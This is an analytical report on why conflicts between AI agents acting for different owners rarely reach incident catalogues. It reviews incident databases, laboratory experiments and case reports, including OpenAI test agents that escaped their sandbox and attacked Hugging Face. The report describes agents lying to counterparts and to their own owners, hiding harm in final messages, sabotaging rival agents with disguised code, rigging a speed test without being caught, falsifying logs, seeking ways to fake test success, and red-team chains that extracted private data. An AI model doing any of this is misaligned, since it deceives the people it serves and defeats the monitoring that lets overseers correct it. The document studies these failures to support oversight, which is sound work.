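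Missing labels are also fairly easy to add later. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a program that uses a language model to search an incident database for cases that fit a question. Someone could run it on all 1,600 incidents with the question "Did agents acting for different owners deal with each other?" This would find any conflict that the reports describe clearly enough, but not conflicts that were never reported.

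Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from a harm to a database entry into six filters. These largely match the steps from noticing to filing, with separate filters for making a record that survives and for fitting the database's scope. A better form could help with filing and scope, and perhaps with recognition if it prompted people to ask the right question. The renewal would normally not reach any of these three stages, because nobody would notice it. It also resembles the kind of harm that Mengesha and colleagues consider least likely to reach a database, which is subtle, spread over many victims and against the responsible party's interest to disclose.

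Whether an agent's false statement gets reported can depend on who receives it. In a real case from 2025, the AI support agent of Cursor, a maker of coding software, told customers that a login fault was the result of a rule limiting them to one device. Wang, Xiao and colleagues recount that no such rule existed, and that customers complained in public and reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The case is now in both the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Like the sales agent in the renewal, Cursor's agent invented a commercial term, but the people who received the answer were annoyed enough to talk about it. If they had sent agents to ask, some of those agents might have noted the rule and carried on.

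An owner can't count on its agent to report the problem. In 77 of the 136 ROGUE-AI sessions where agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, the agent's final message omitted or denied it. For agents built on GPT-5.6-luna, the figure was 18 of 49. METR is more optimistic about the incidents on its list. It says routine monitoring could have caught them all, because no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its log. That reasoning holds only when one agent's log is enough to show the misconduct. A monitor on the buyer's side of the renewal would have seen only a polite answer about an expired discount, with no sign of misconduct.

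The catalogues therefore seem to miss conflicts more because they depend on news and voluntary disclosure than because of how their forms are designed. The forms matter more when a fact was not established at the time. For example, some reports of a company's chatbot misleading a "customer" may involve customers who had sent an agent, and if the journalist never asked, nobody can find out later by searching the text. A field for each agent's owner would be useful mainly because it would prompt people to ask while someone could still answer.

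### Counts without a denominator

The registry's compilers reject any use of its 487 records to estimate failure rates, the prevalence of a problem or the risk of a particular vendor. They treat the records as a selection of public disclosures, with no figures for how many agents were running or how many tasks they did. They cite the precedent of NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation, which states that its reports can't show the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

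The compilers found actual harm in 8% of the records on AI assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. Much of this difference may come from how the cases came to light, and the compilers decline to treat it as an effect of autonomy. Disclosures or demonstrations by researchers, who usually stop before anyone is harmed, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. A comparison between multi-agent and single-agent records would have the same problem.

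Eight of the 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI collection, about 4%, involve multi-agent systems. Nobody knows what share of all agent use involves such systems, so they could be unusually troublesome or unusually safe. The collection has 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, an increase that is equally hard to interpret without usage figures.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared 20 incidents in the AIAAIC repository with 16 in the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. The two lists contain 30 different incidents, while the simple capture-recapture formula gives a total of 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53, including those missing from both lists. Catalogues built largely on news therefore seem to miss many agent incidents, even among those that the press reports. The estimate is rough because editors may title the same incident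 differently.

The dates of these counts favour the single-owner explanation. The snapshot behind the 695 incidents is from June 2026, and the registry's collection closed on 5 September, three days before Meta launched Muse. Only the ROGUE-AI collection extends into the period when large numbers of people had personal agents that could negotiate for them, and it covers less than two months of that period. Few earlier conflicts would be on record even if every one had been detected and reported.

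## Experiments that record every agent

Catalogues can only contain conflicts that somebody noticed. Laboratory experiments don't have that limit, because the researchers run all the agents, keep all the logs and know the facts the agents are arguing about. They can identify a false statement by comparing it with a record such as a price file, then check whether the agent that received it, or that agent's owner, could have detected it.

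Experiments can therefore directly test whether current agents get into conflicts that one side's log would not show, which is one part of the visibility explanation. They are much less useful for measuring how often this happens, because researchers choose the situations and sometimes tell the agents to deceive.

### The Salesforce study

The Salesforce study gives the most detailed account of failures between agents of different owners. Shekkizhar and colleagues put each agent in its own isolated container with private documents, tools, login details and a brief from the party it represented. Agents could look each other up in a directory and send messages through a hub that the researchers ran, but they couldn't open each other's files. The agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and ran in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which are commercial products that connect a model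 to tools.

Of the 488 scenarios, 374 were cooperative, such as several specialists preparing one legal document. In another 56, the agents shared a task but had partly different incentives. Only 58 put them in direct competition, in car sales, auctions, escrow disputes and contract talks, so most of the failures in the study are not conflicts in the narrow sense. They are still informative because an owner has the same view of a counterpart's mistakes as of its lies.

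The researchers scored each run at three layers:

- *Environment state (L0)* is what happened on the machines: the commands each agent ran, what came back and what it saved.
- *Artifact correctness (L1)* is the quality of the final product, such as a memo, a database entry or a contract. The researchers compared it with a known answer or a list of criteria.
- *Agent conduct (L2)* is how each agent behaved in its messages. A language model scored disclosure, disloyalty to the owner, failure to verify and misrepresentation. A separate check compared agents' claims with their recorded actions, and people confirmed its findings by hand.

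In the licence renewal, L0 would show the sales agent opening a price file that listed a $40 discount. L1 would show a valid renewal at $400, within the buyer's ceiling, and the run would pass. The lie would appear only at L2, when someone compared the sales agent's message with the L0 record. The buyer would normally have the L1 result and its own agent's half of the L0 record.

The taxonomy by Shekkizhar and colleagues has 20 kinds of failure in four groups. To build it, they first had software tag events such as an agent filing its work before a reply arrived. They then annotated runs and merged labels until the categories stopped changing, and checked the important labels against the logs.

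| Group | Kinds | What goes wrong | Example from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent doesn't find out what another can do, or passes on a task with its limits changed | An agent that could reach the web reports that it has no access |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Agents have a wrong picture of each other's information, or file records that disagree | An agent lists a document as missing without asking the agent that holds it |
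| Verification | 4 | An agent relies on an unchecked claim, or sees a contradiction and carries on | An escrow agent spots two different tracking numbers and still withholds a refund that was due |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent acts against its owner's legitimate interest or the rules of the market | A seller's agent tells the buyer's agent its owner's lowest price |

The taxonomy judges each agent by its duties to its own owner and by the rules of the market, without considering the other side's interests. In the licence renewal, the buyer's agent clearly fails because it relied on an unchecked claim. The lie would count as a failure only if it broke the market's rules or went against the vendor's legitimate interest. The number of failures under this taxonomy is therefore not the number of conflicts, even in the competitive scenarios.

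### Claims that nobody checked

In an antitrust scenario, an agent writing a memo listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not provided". Two agents in its directory had them, but it had contacted neither. In a zoning scenario, the agent writing the memo noted that nobody had supplied the extracts from the local ordinance. The only other agent in the run had them. The two memos scored 0.75 and 0.91 out of 1, because the scoring measured how many of the criteria the finished document met.

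A client who read the zoning memo would see a careful note about a gap in the file. In a sales scenario, the coordinating agent went further and recorded that the marketing agent had failed to issue a record, although none of the run's four messages had gone to marketing. Anyone who read the coordinator's log could discover this, but most readers of the filed note would assume that marketing had been slow. The marketing agent's owner would have nothing in its own log to suggest that another agent had blamed marketing.

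Records can also contradict each other without anyone comparing them. In a simulated security incident, the agent in command reported a fault in a content-delivery service, while the forensics agent reported misuse of an access credential. The commander had withheld the entry that would have settled the question. Both reports passed validation, and each would have looked complete to someone who read only that one. Two agents negotiating a cloud contract avoided this problem by comparing their terms line by line before filing, but the message system didn't require them to.

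The study's best-known result is that no agent went back to a source to test a counterpart's factual claim. This result covers only the search for new evidence. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, and some noticed that a claim contradicted a record they already had. Checks against new evidence took place only where the procedure required them, as in a software handover where an automatic comparison rejected one version of a file and accepted a later one. Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI tools to tag the runs and acknowledge that they may have missed failures, so they could also have missed an occasional check.

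Under more favourable conditions, agents can catch a liar without being told to look for one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. However, a purchasing agent that asks one vendor about one discount has no other report to compare the answer with, and a better model would not change that.

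### Eight tents, seen from each side

The Salesforce runs include a deal that failed because of a false statement. A shopper's agent wanted eight two-person tents of a particular model by the scenario's deadline of 26 September 2036. The merchant had 40, but its agent said that only two were left, both on display, and that the other six would have to wait for a factory delivery in 18 days.

The shopper's agent noticed that the merchant's public shipping board listed a carton of these tents due to leave the warehouse on 11 September, and it wrote that the two accounts were inconsistent. It asked how many tents the warehouse held and whether eight could go out that day. The merchant's agent replied that it couldn't disclose stock figures and repeated that it had no way to deliver eight in time. The shopper's agent then gave up.

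| Position | What it can see | How the outcome looks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | The order for eight tents, the public shipping board, the merchant's replies, no purchase | A shop that was short of stock |
| Merchant | 40 tents in stock, the statement that two were left, no order | An enquiry that came to nothing |
| Researchers | All of the above | A purchase that met the shopper's terms was possible, and a false statement prevented it |

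The two final records agree: one shows no purchase and the other shows no order. Someone who compared only these records would find nothing wrong, and neither side's accounts would show a loss because no money moved. The clue is in the middle of the shopper's log, where the agent points out the contradiction. Someone who read that far could become suspicious but would need the merchant's stock figures to be sure.

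The scenario is somewhat artificial. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the merchant's agent "covering", which appears to mean that it had private instructions to maintain a false account. Real shops with 40 tents also usually want to sell them. A shop would more plausibly pretend to be running low to hurry a buyer into paying full price. The shopper would then go home with a tent and have even less reason to complain.

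In another run, a third party heard both sides and still reached the wrong result. A buyer and a seller disagreed about a $428 parcel, and an escrow agent had to decide who got the money. The buyer's agent said the parcel had gone to the wrong address and was on its way back. The seller's agent gave a different tracking number and said the parcel had reached the right ZIP code. The escrow agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed and refused to pay the seller, but it believed the claim about the ZIP code, so it also refused the refund. The ZIP code in the seller's own filed record differed from the one in the order, which should have led to a refund. Both sides' messages were not enough to settle the dispute because the deciding fact was in that record.

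### Good results and bad conduct

Companies often judge an agent by its results, such as whether it closed the deal and at what price. The Salesforce runs show that this can miss a breach of confidentiality. In one run, agents for a vendor and a customer negotiated compensation for service failures. The vendor's agent argued against paying for one incident by revealing confidential findings from its owner's internal review of it. The agents then filed matching records of $24,000 in credits, and the settlement passed all ten of the study's outcome checks. These included whether the credit was within each side's limits and whether the vendor had acknowledged the full outage, but none covered confidentiality.

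A similar leak occurred in a lease negotiation. The seller's agent was instructed not to reveal its owner's lowest acceptable price, $350,000, but it included that figure when it confirmed the agreed terms to the buyer's agent. This run also passed every outcome check. Neither leak is a conflict in the narrow sense, since the agents harmed their own owners without deceiving anyone. The outcome checks missed both leaks, but the owners could have found them by reading their own agents' messages.

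*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of negotiation tests in general. Most measure how often agents reach agreement and how much value they obtain, but an agent that closes every deal can still violate every duty it owes its owner.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this on a larger scale, with 11,200 negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight models. In some negotiations, the agent had only written instructions. In others, it could consult a user, played by a language model, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. The user could read the private conversation with their own agent but not the messages between the two agents.

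Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They also misbehaved towards that user in 14.3% of games. One agent, for example, reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48, and others claimed to have sent counteroffers they never sent. Misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to nonexistent rival buyers, roughly doubled. When the user sent only fixed, neutral messages, the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct continued.

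Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and earnings, so an owner who checked only the final price couldn't identify the runs that involved misconduct. Asking the agent wouldn't reliably help either, because some of the misconduct consisted of giving the owner false answers. The agent's log would help, because it contains both the real offer of $48 and the false report of $52.

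These figures include honest errors as well as deception. For example, one category covers false statements about how far the talks have progressed, which an agent could make out of confusion. A separate language model identified the misconduct, both sides always used the same model, and the users were simulated. The 14.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often people's agents lie to them.

### Agents with incompatible orders

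Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents came into open conflict without being told to fight. The researchers started three copies of the same model on separate machines and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in place, and the agents didn't know at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched the agents for four hours each time.

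Every model tested soon treated the changes to its work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others. Agents shut down one another's programs and accounts, and some disguised their own code to look harmless or like another agent's work. The researchers classified how each run ended:

- *Force*: one agent locked the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one agent stopped taking part.
- *Truce*: all the agents agreed to a way of ending the conflict.
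- *Not settled*: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens in the latter group. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked out the rest and later restored their access, so a truce did not mean that the agents had behaved well throughout.

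In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, wrote notes explaining what had happened and asked for a human to step in. They had usually sabotaged one another by then, so an owner who relied on such a request would have learned of the conflict late. Anthropic gives no figure for how often agents asked for a human, and does not describe any doing so in runs that ended by force.

Conflicts that end peacefully could also leave an owner uninformed. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the competing versions for speed and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust considered which tests would favour Rust while seeming neutral, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. If three companies had owned these agents, two would have found their task unfinished and only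 the agents' agreement as an explanation. They would have needed the winning agent's reasoning to discover that the contest was slanted.

One laboratory owned all three agents and they all ran on the same model, so by the definition used here this was a simulation of a cross-owner conflict. This kind of conflict is also unusually visible, because when agents fight over one machine, programs stop working, accounts close and someone is likely to investigate. Disguised code makes it harder to work out who was responsible, but it doesn't hide that something went wrong. Such conflicts probably have a much higher capture rate than a lie about a discount, so if they were common among real owners, catalogues should contain at least some of them.

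### Requests that lose their source

A conflict can also involve more than two agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a forum, exchanged private messages and traded goods. The testers acted as attackers to see what would spread through the network.

In one test, the attacker used another agent to get personal information that a target agent held for its owner. The attacker gave this go-between a pretext for asking the questions, and the go-between wrote its own friendly message to the target without mentioning the attacker. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability arrangements, which the go-between passed on to the attacker.

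The target's log shows a helpful colleague asking about its work, but no trace of the attacker. If the target's owner noticed the leak, the obvious suspect would be the go-between, whose owner knew nothing about it. The go-between's log does contain the attacker's request, so an investigator with both logs could follow the chain. The investigator would need another log for each additional go-between, possibly from another owner. Microsoft Research concluded that this pattern is visible only to someone who can trace messages across the network, which no single agent can do.

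In a second test, testers got one agent to post a false accusation against another in the forum. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting evidence. Everyone on the platform could see the conflict, but nothing in the activity pointed to the attacker. The owner of the agent that made the accusation had neither written nor approved it. A report based on the forum would probably have blamed the wrong party.

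People planned these attacks, so they show what happens to the evidence but little about how often agents come into conflict on their own. The agents also became harder to fool. A few started warning others about suspicious requests, and one wrote a widely read post on privacy. Agents later used the post's language to refuse attacks that had worked before.

### What owners notice

All the owners in these experiments were simulated, absent or unaware of the test, except in *Project Deal*, Anthropic's trial with its own employees. In that trial, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did.

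The price gap could be large for a single item. In one run a weaker agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and in another a stronger agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. A seller who saw only the first sale would have no reason to think another $27 was available.

In the survey, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the results, without saying which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

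With only 28 people, this result is weak evidence either way. The true rate at which people prefer the stronger model's results could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so a larger trial might find that people can often tell the difference when they see both sets of results. Ordinary owners see only one set, so they should find a small loss even harder to notice.

The trial also produced a harmless false statement between agents of different owners. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks the model was imitating a person. The claim is obviously false because software doesn't move house, but a seller's agent could just as easily invent another interested buyer, and the recipient would have no such clue.

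How much owners notice also depends on how much they delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment with human participants, 44% preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, and only 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them, although the delegate produced the largest gains. The instructions deliberately omitted how well the AI performed, so preferences might shift once people know. But if many owners want to make the decisions themselves, more people will follow their negotiations closely and should catch more of what goes wrong. This helps less when they rely on their agent's summary, which can be false, as with the misreported $48 offer.

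### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Together, the experiments show that current agents can deceive or obstruct one another in ways that would not appear in one side's log. Several features of the experiments make their rates of misconduct unsuitable as estimates for real markets.

Researchers often supplied the motive for misconduct. In the Salesforce car market, buyers' agents on some models colluded in almost every market when their instructions encouraged it, and none did without that encouragement. Even where nobody ordered misconduct, researchers chose situations in which it was likely. Suppose that agents lie in 30% of test runs where the seller has something to hide, and that they don't lie in real dealings unlike those runs. If one real dealing in ten resembles the test runs, the rate of lying in ordinary use is 3%. If only one in a thousand does, the rate is 0.03%. The experiments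 can't establish what share of real dealings resembles the test runs.

Results also depend on the model. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often. Anthropic's results went from mostly force or stalemate with some models to almost entirely truce with others in use within the same year, so a rate measured on one model could soon be out of date. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, compared agents' messages with their private reasoning and found recurring mismatches. Whether buyers or sellers had more mismatches depended on which company made the model. A language model identified the mismatches, and the study presents them as exploratory, not as estimates of how common intentional deception is.

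It is also hard to define what counts as dishonesty. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had agents bargain when one side knew more than the other. A language model scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (an outright lie) to 4, with 2 as neutral. Agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored between about 1.0 and 1.3. They rarely lied outright, but often made misleading claims or withheld information that would have helped the other side. The less-informed agents tended to believe them.

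The honesty scale covers both legitimate secrecy about one's lowest price and misleading claims, so its scores can't be converted into a rate of conflicts. The scores do suggest that the invented renewal may be unusually easy to prove, because it includes a plainly false statement about a discount. A sales agent that says "most customers renew at list price" might be telling the truth and still lead a buyer to overpay by $40. Even an auditor with both logs and the price file might struggle to decide whether to count that statement as deception.

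Only one of these experiments began with an event outside the laboratory. Anthropic says that behaviour it observed in a real deployment inspired its test of agents with incompatible orders. It does not say whose agents were involved or how anyone noticed the behaviour.

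## Case reports with evidence held by several parties

After a real incident, unlike in a laboratory, someone has to find out who holds records, obtain them and work out which entries describe the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. In a third case, Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of a shopping agent.

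In these cases, one owner's agents interacted with another organisation's computer systems, not necessarily its agents. None is clearly a conflict in the narrow sense. The cases can show how having evidence split between several parties delays discovery, even when the harm is large enough for people to investigate, but not how often such conflicts happen.

### One break-in, two investigations

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they reached the internet and one another, and some attacked Hugging Face. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

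| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test whose agents are using a message board, and let the test continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, shut it down, and resume testing two days later | |
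| 9–13 July | Nobody connects the agents' activity with Hugging Face | Agents attack, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | | The company announces that it has contained an attack by AI agents and told law enforcement, but doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to unexpected behaviour in the same kind of test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | |
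| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and get in touch | Staff recognise the credentials and find other matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

On 17 July, OpenAI, which held the logs of the agents that had carried out the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

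The earlier rows show that a company can have all its agents' logs and still miss what they are doing. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although some of their colleagues had seen it. Two firms that pooled their logs could therefore still miss a conflict between their agents if nobody checked the logs for one.

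Hugging Face did better with less information. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff then used other AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff could tell from the speed and pattern of the activity that agents were behind it, but not whose agents they were.

### How the two companies found the match

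Details that appeared in both companies' evidence revealed the link. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face's systems in an account at an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

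Each of these matches would have been hard to interpret alone, because a stolen credential can pass between many people and several intruders can use one storage account. Together, the matches made it likely that the companies were investigating the same event. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two public announcements were five days apart. About a week had passed since the attack ended, and nearly two weeks since it began.

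The companies might have taken longer if the agents had left fewer traces or if OpenAI had not called. Hugging Face could publish its first account without knowing who owned the agents, but a public report could name both sides only if OpenAI recognised and admitted its part in the incident.

In the licence renewal, the buyer knows whose agent it is dealing with but doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that it had been attacked before it knew who was responsible. Matching the two logs from the renewal would be easy, but nobody has a reason to do it.

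### Records in other hands

Neither company had all the evidence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions by comparing its own platform's logs with logs the agents had left on another company's server. Its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs while fighting off the intrusion.

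| Holder | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' instructions, reasoning and actions, their message board, and internal security alerts | Hugging Face's own record of what happened on its systems |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own platform and some agent logs from the outside server | Who owned the agents and what they had been told to do |
| A threat-intelligence firm | 510 files from two public repositories the agents had used for storage | Most of the attack, since the uploads spanned less than nine hours |
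| A link-shortening service | Almost a million short links, many containing pieces of the agents' code | Any explanation of what the pieces were for |

The threat-intelligence firm collected its files, described in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, through automatic monitoring during the attack, which lasted about 108 hours. The links drew attention only in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public information, describes how researchers followed chains of these links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of software. The researchers told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later.

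Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but not about this set of links. The company said that their contents duplicated material it already had, so the public learned much more from the discovery than the company did. Still, the links had been open to anyone for more than two months, and neither company's published account had used the evidence in them.

The accounts also changed as more evidence came in. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected the length of the campaign and its description of the affected datasets. On 30 July, it clarified that the makers of the test had no part in running it for OpenAI, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside server. A catalogue entry based on the first announcement would have described the attack accurately but not identified the agents' owner. An entry written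 a week later could have named the owner and still misdescribed the other parties.

### What outside reviewers could read

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as press coverage of OpenAI's own report.

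The reviewers had unusually good access to OpenAI's side of the evidence. They read or searched the logs of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. However, they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems, and they could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. Both of their main datasets came from OpenAI, so they did not independently compare OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's.

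Wijk and colleagues list further limits on what they could investigate and publish:

- *Dates.* OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the logs dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later actions against OpenAI's own systems.
- *Questions.* The parties agreed on seven, covering the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the influence of the test itself. Whether similar incidents had happened before was out of scope, as were the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's investigation.
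- *Publication.* The reviewers could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100.

The reviewers say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and that they took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Fortune (2026) reports criticism of the review's narrow scope and of the six days the reviewers spent at OpenAI's offices.

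OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the reviewers logs it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, about 285 in the first two visits. The reviewers pointed out gaps, and on their third visit they received 1,196 logs, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE" was an agent that had organised much of the work, and not a stage in the agents' project, as they had thought. An auditor who sees only the logs that a company considers relevant could make the same kind of mistake without finding out.

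Hugging Face inferred from its own evidence that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test. The reviewers, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many of them already believed their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to fake success. Motive matters when an auditor has to distinguish a lie from a mistake, and in this case the agents' owner held the best evidence of it.

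Even the owner's logs were not entirely reliable. At least 96 of the agents' logs, roughly 7%, contained false entries that agents had produced while testing ways to disguise their actions. The reviewers found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. The other side's records are therefore useful even when an owner cooperates fully, because an agent that falsified its own log would also have to alter the log of the system it attacked to keep the two consistent.

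The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the reviewers took some time to catch. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices, which suggests that few owners could afford an investigation of this depth.

### The Medicare portal

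In the Australian case, the affected party found out after a longer delay. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Wang and colleagues record that in September the government began investigating the agent's access to its health portals, including one for Medicare statistics.

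A delay of about three months between the breach and the notification could mean that the agent's owner discovered the breach late, or that it discovered the breach early and took a long time to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with late discovery, while slow disclosure depends on incentives and rules. The two dates don't show how much of the delay came from each.

A reconstruction suggests why the portal's operator might not notice such a breach on its own. Wang and colleagues imitated the incident offline, using a browser with a saved sign-in for the restricted part of a portal. Five current models used it to enter that area in 14 of 15 sessions, but never did so in 30 comparison sessions without the hazard. If the real agent also used a valid sign-in, its visit might have looked authorised in the portal's log. The reconstruction can't establish what the real log contained or why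 the notification took so long.

### A shopping agent in court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity became public because Amazon chose to sue. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon filed a complaint in a federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had made the agent's visits look like those of a person using Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity publicly replied that its agent acts on the customer's instructions and should have the same permissions as the customer. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month.

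The customer, the agent and Perplexity were on one side of this dispute, and Amazon's website was on the other. Nobody had to prove that a second agent had lied. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop objects, so the case provides little evidence about deception between agents during a sale.

It does show how an affected company can put a dispute on the public record without the other side's consent. A complaint sets out one party's evidence, the other party has to respond, and each can ask the court to order the other to hand over relevant documents. Such orders could in principle bring together both logs and the price file from the licence renewal.

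However, a company has to identify a problem before it can sue, and the problem has to be worth the cost of suing. Amazon says it had first asked Perplexity to keep purchasing agents out of its store about a year earlier, so even a dispute between two well-known companies stayed private for a long time. A buyer who has lost $40 would not sue. Thousands of buyers could share the cost of a lawsuit, but someone would first have to discover that they had all received the same false answer.

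Amazon's allegation also suggests that a company with perfect logs may still mistake an agent for a person if the agent presents itself as an ordinary browser.

### How the cases bear on the two explanations

These cases count against a strong form of the visibility explanation, in which harm caused by one organisation's agents to another almost never becomes public. Hugging Face noticed the attack, recognised that agents were responsible and reported it within about a week of its start, before the agents' owner had given it any help. The Medicare breach became known although its direct effects were minor. If agents of different owners were often doing serious, concentrated damage to one another, we should expect at least some of those cases to be public too.

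The cases are less reassuring about small losses. The attack on Hugging Face caused unusual activity on the systems of a company that had a security team and a strong reason to investigate, whereas the licence renewal would not trigger an alert.

Smaller incidents came to light after the large one. While reviewing the attack, OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. In two of those four accounts, the agents had only read information. Three of the researchers behind the Swarm traces investigation run a start-up called Parse. They learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product in June.

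Extra scrutiny brought more cases to light, as it did after Arthur Andersen's collapse. This modestly supports a weaker visibility explanation, in which large harms become public but many smaller ones surface only if somebody is already looking. The support is modest because some affected account holders may have noticed the intrusions themselves, there is no figure for how many intrusions remain undiscovered, and breaking into an account differs from negotiating dishonestly.

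The ownership of the agents in the best-known cases doesn't settle the question either. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses three prominent incidents:

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
- Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.
- A hacking group divided a spying campaign among several Claude agents so that each task looked harmless.

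In each case, one party ran all the agents. This may be because most multi-agent systems have one owner. It may also be because an incident is easier to document when one organisation can read all the agents' logs, as OpenAI could.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of serious incidents with several agents involve a single owner, and that all incidents are equally likely to become well known. The chance that three well-known incidents each involve a single owner is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Now suppose that only half of the incidents involve a single owner, but that these are nine times as likely to become well known as the rest. Single-owner cases would still make up 90% of the well-known ones and the chance would still be about 73%, so finding three such cases would not favour either account.

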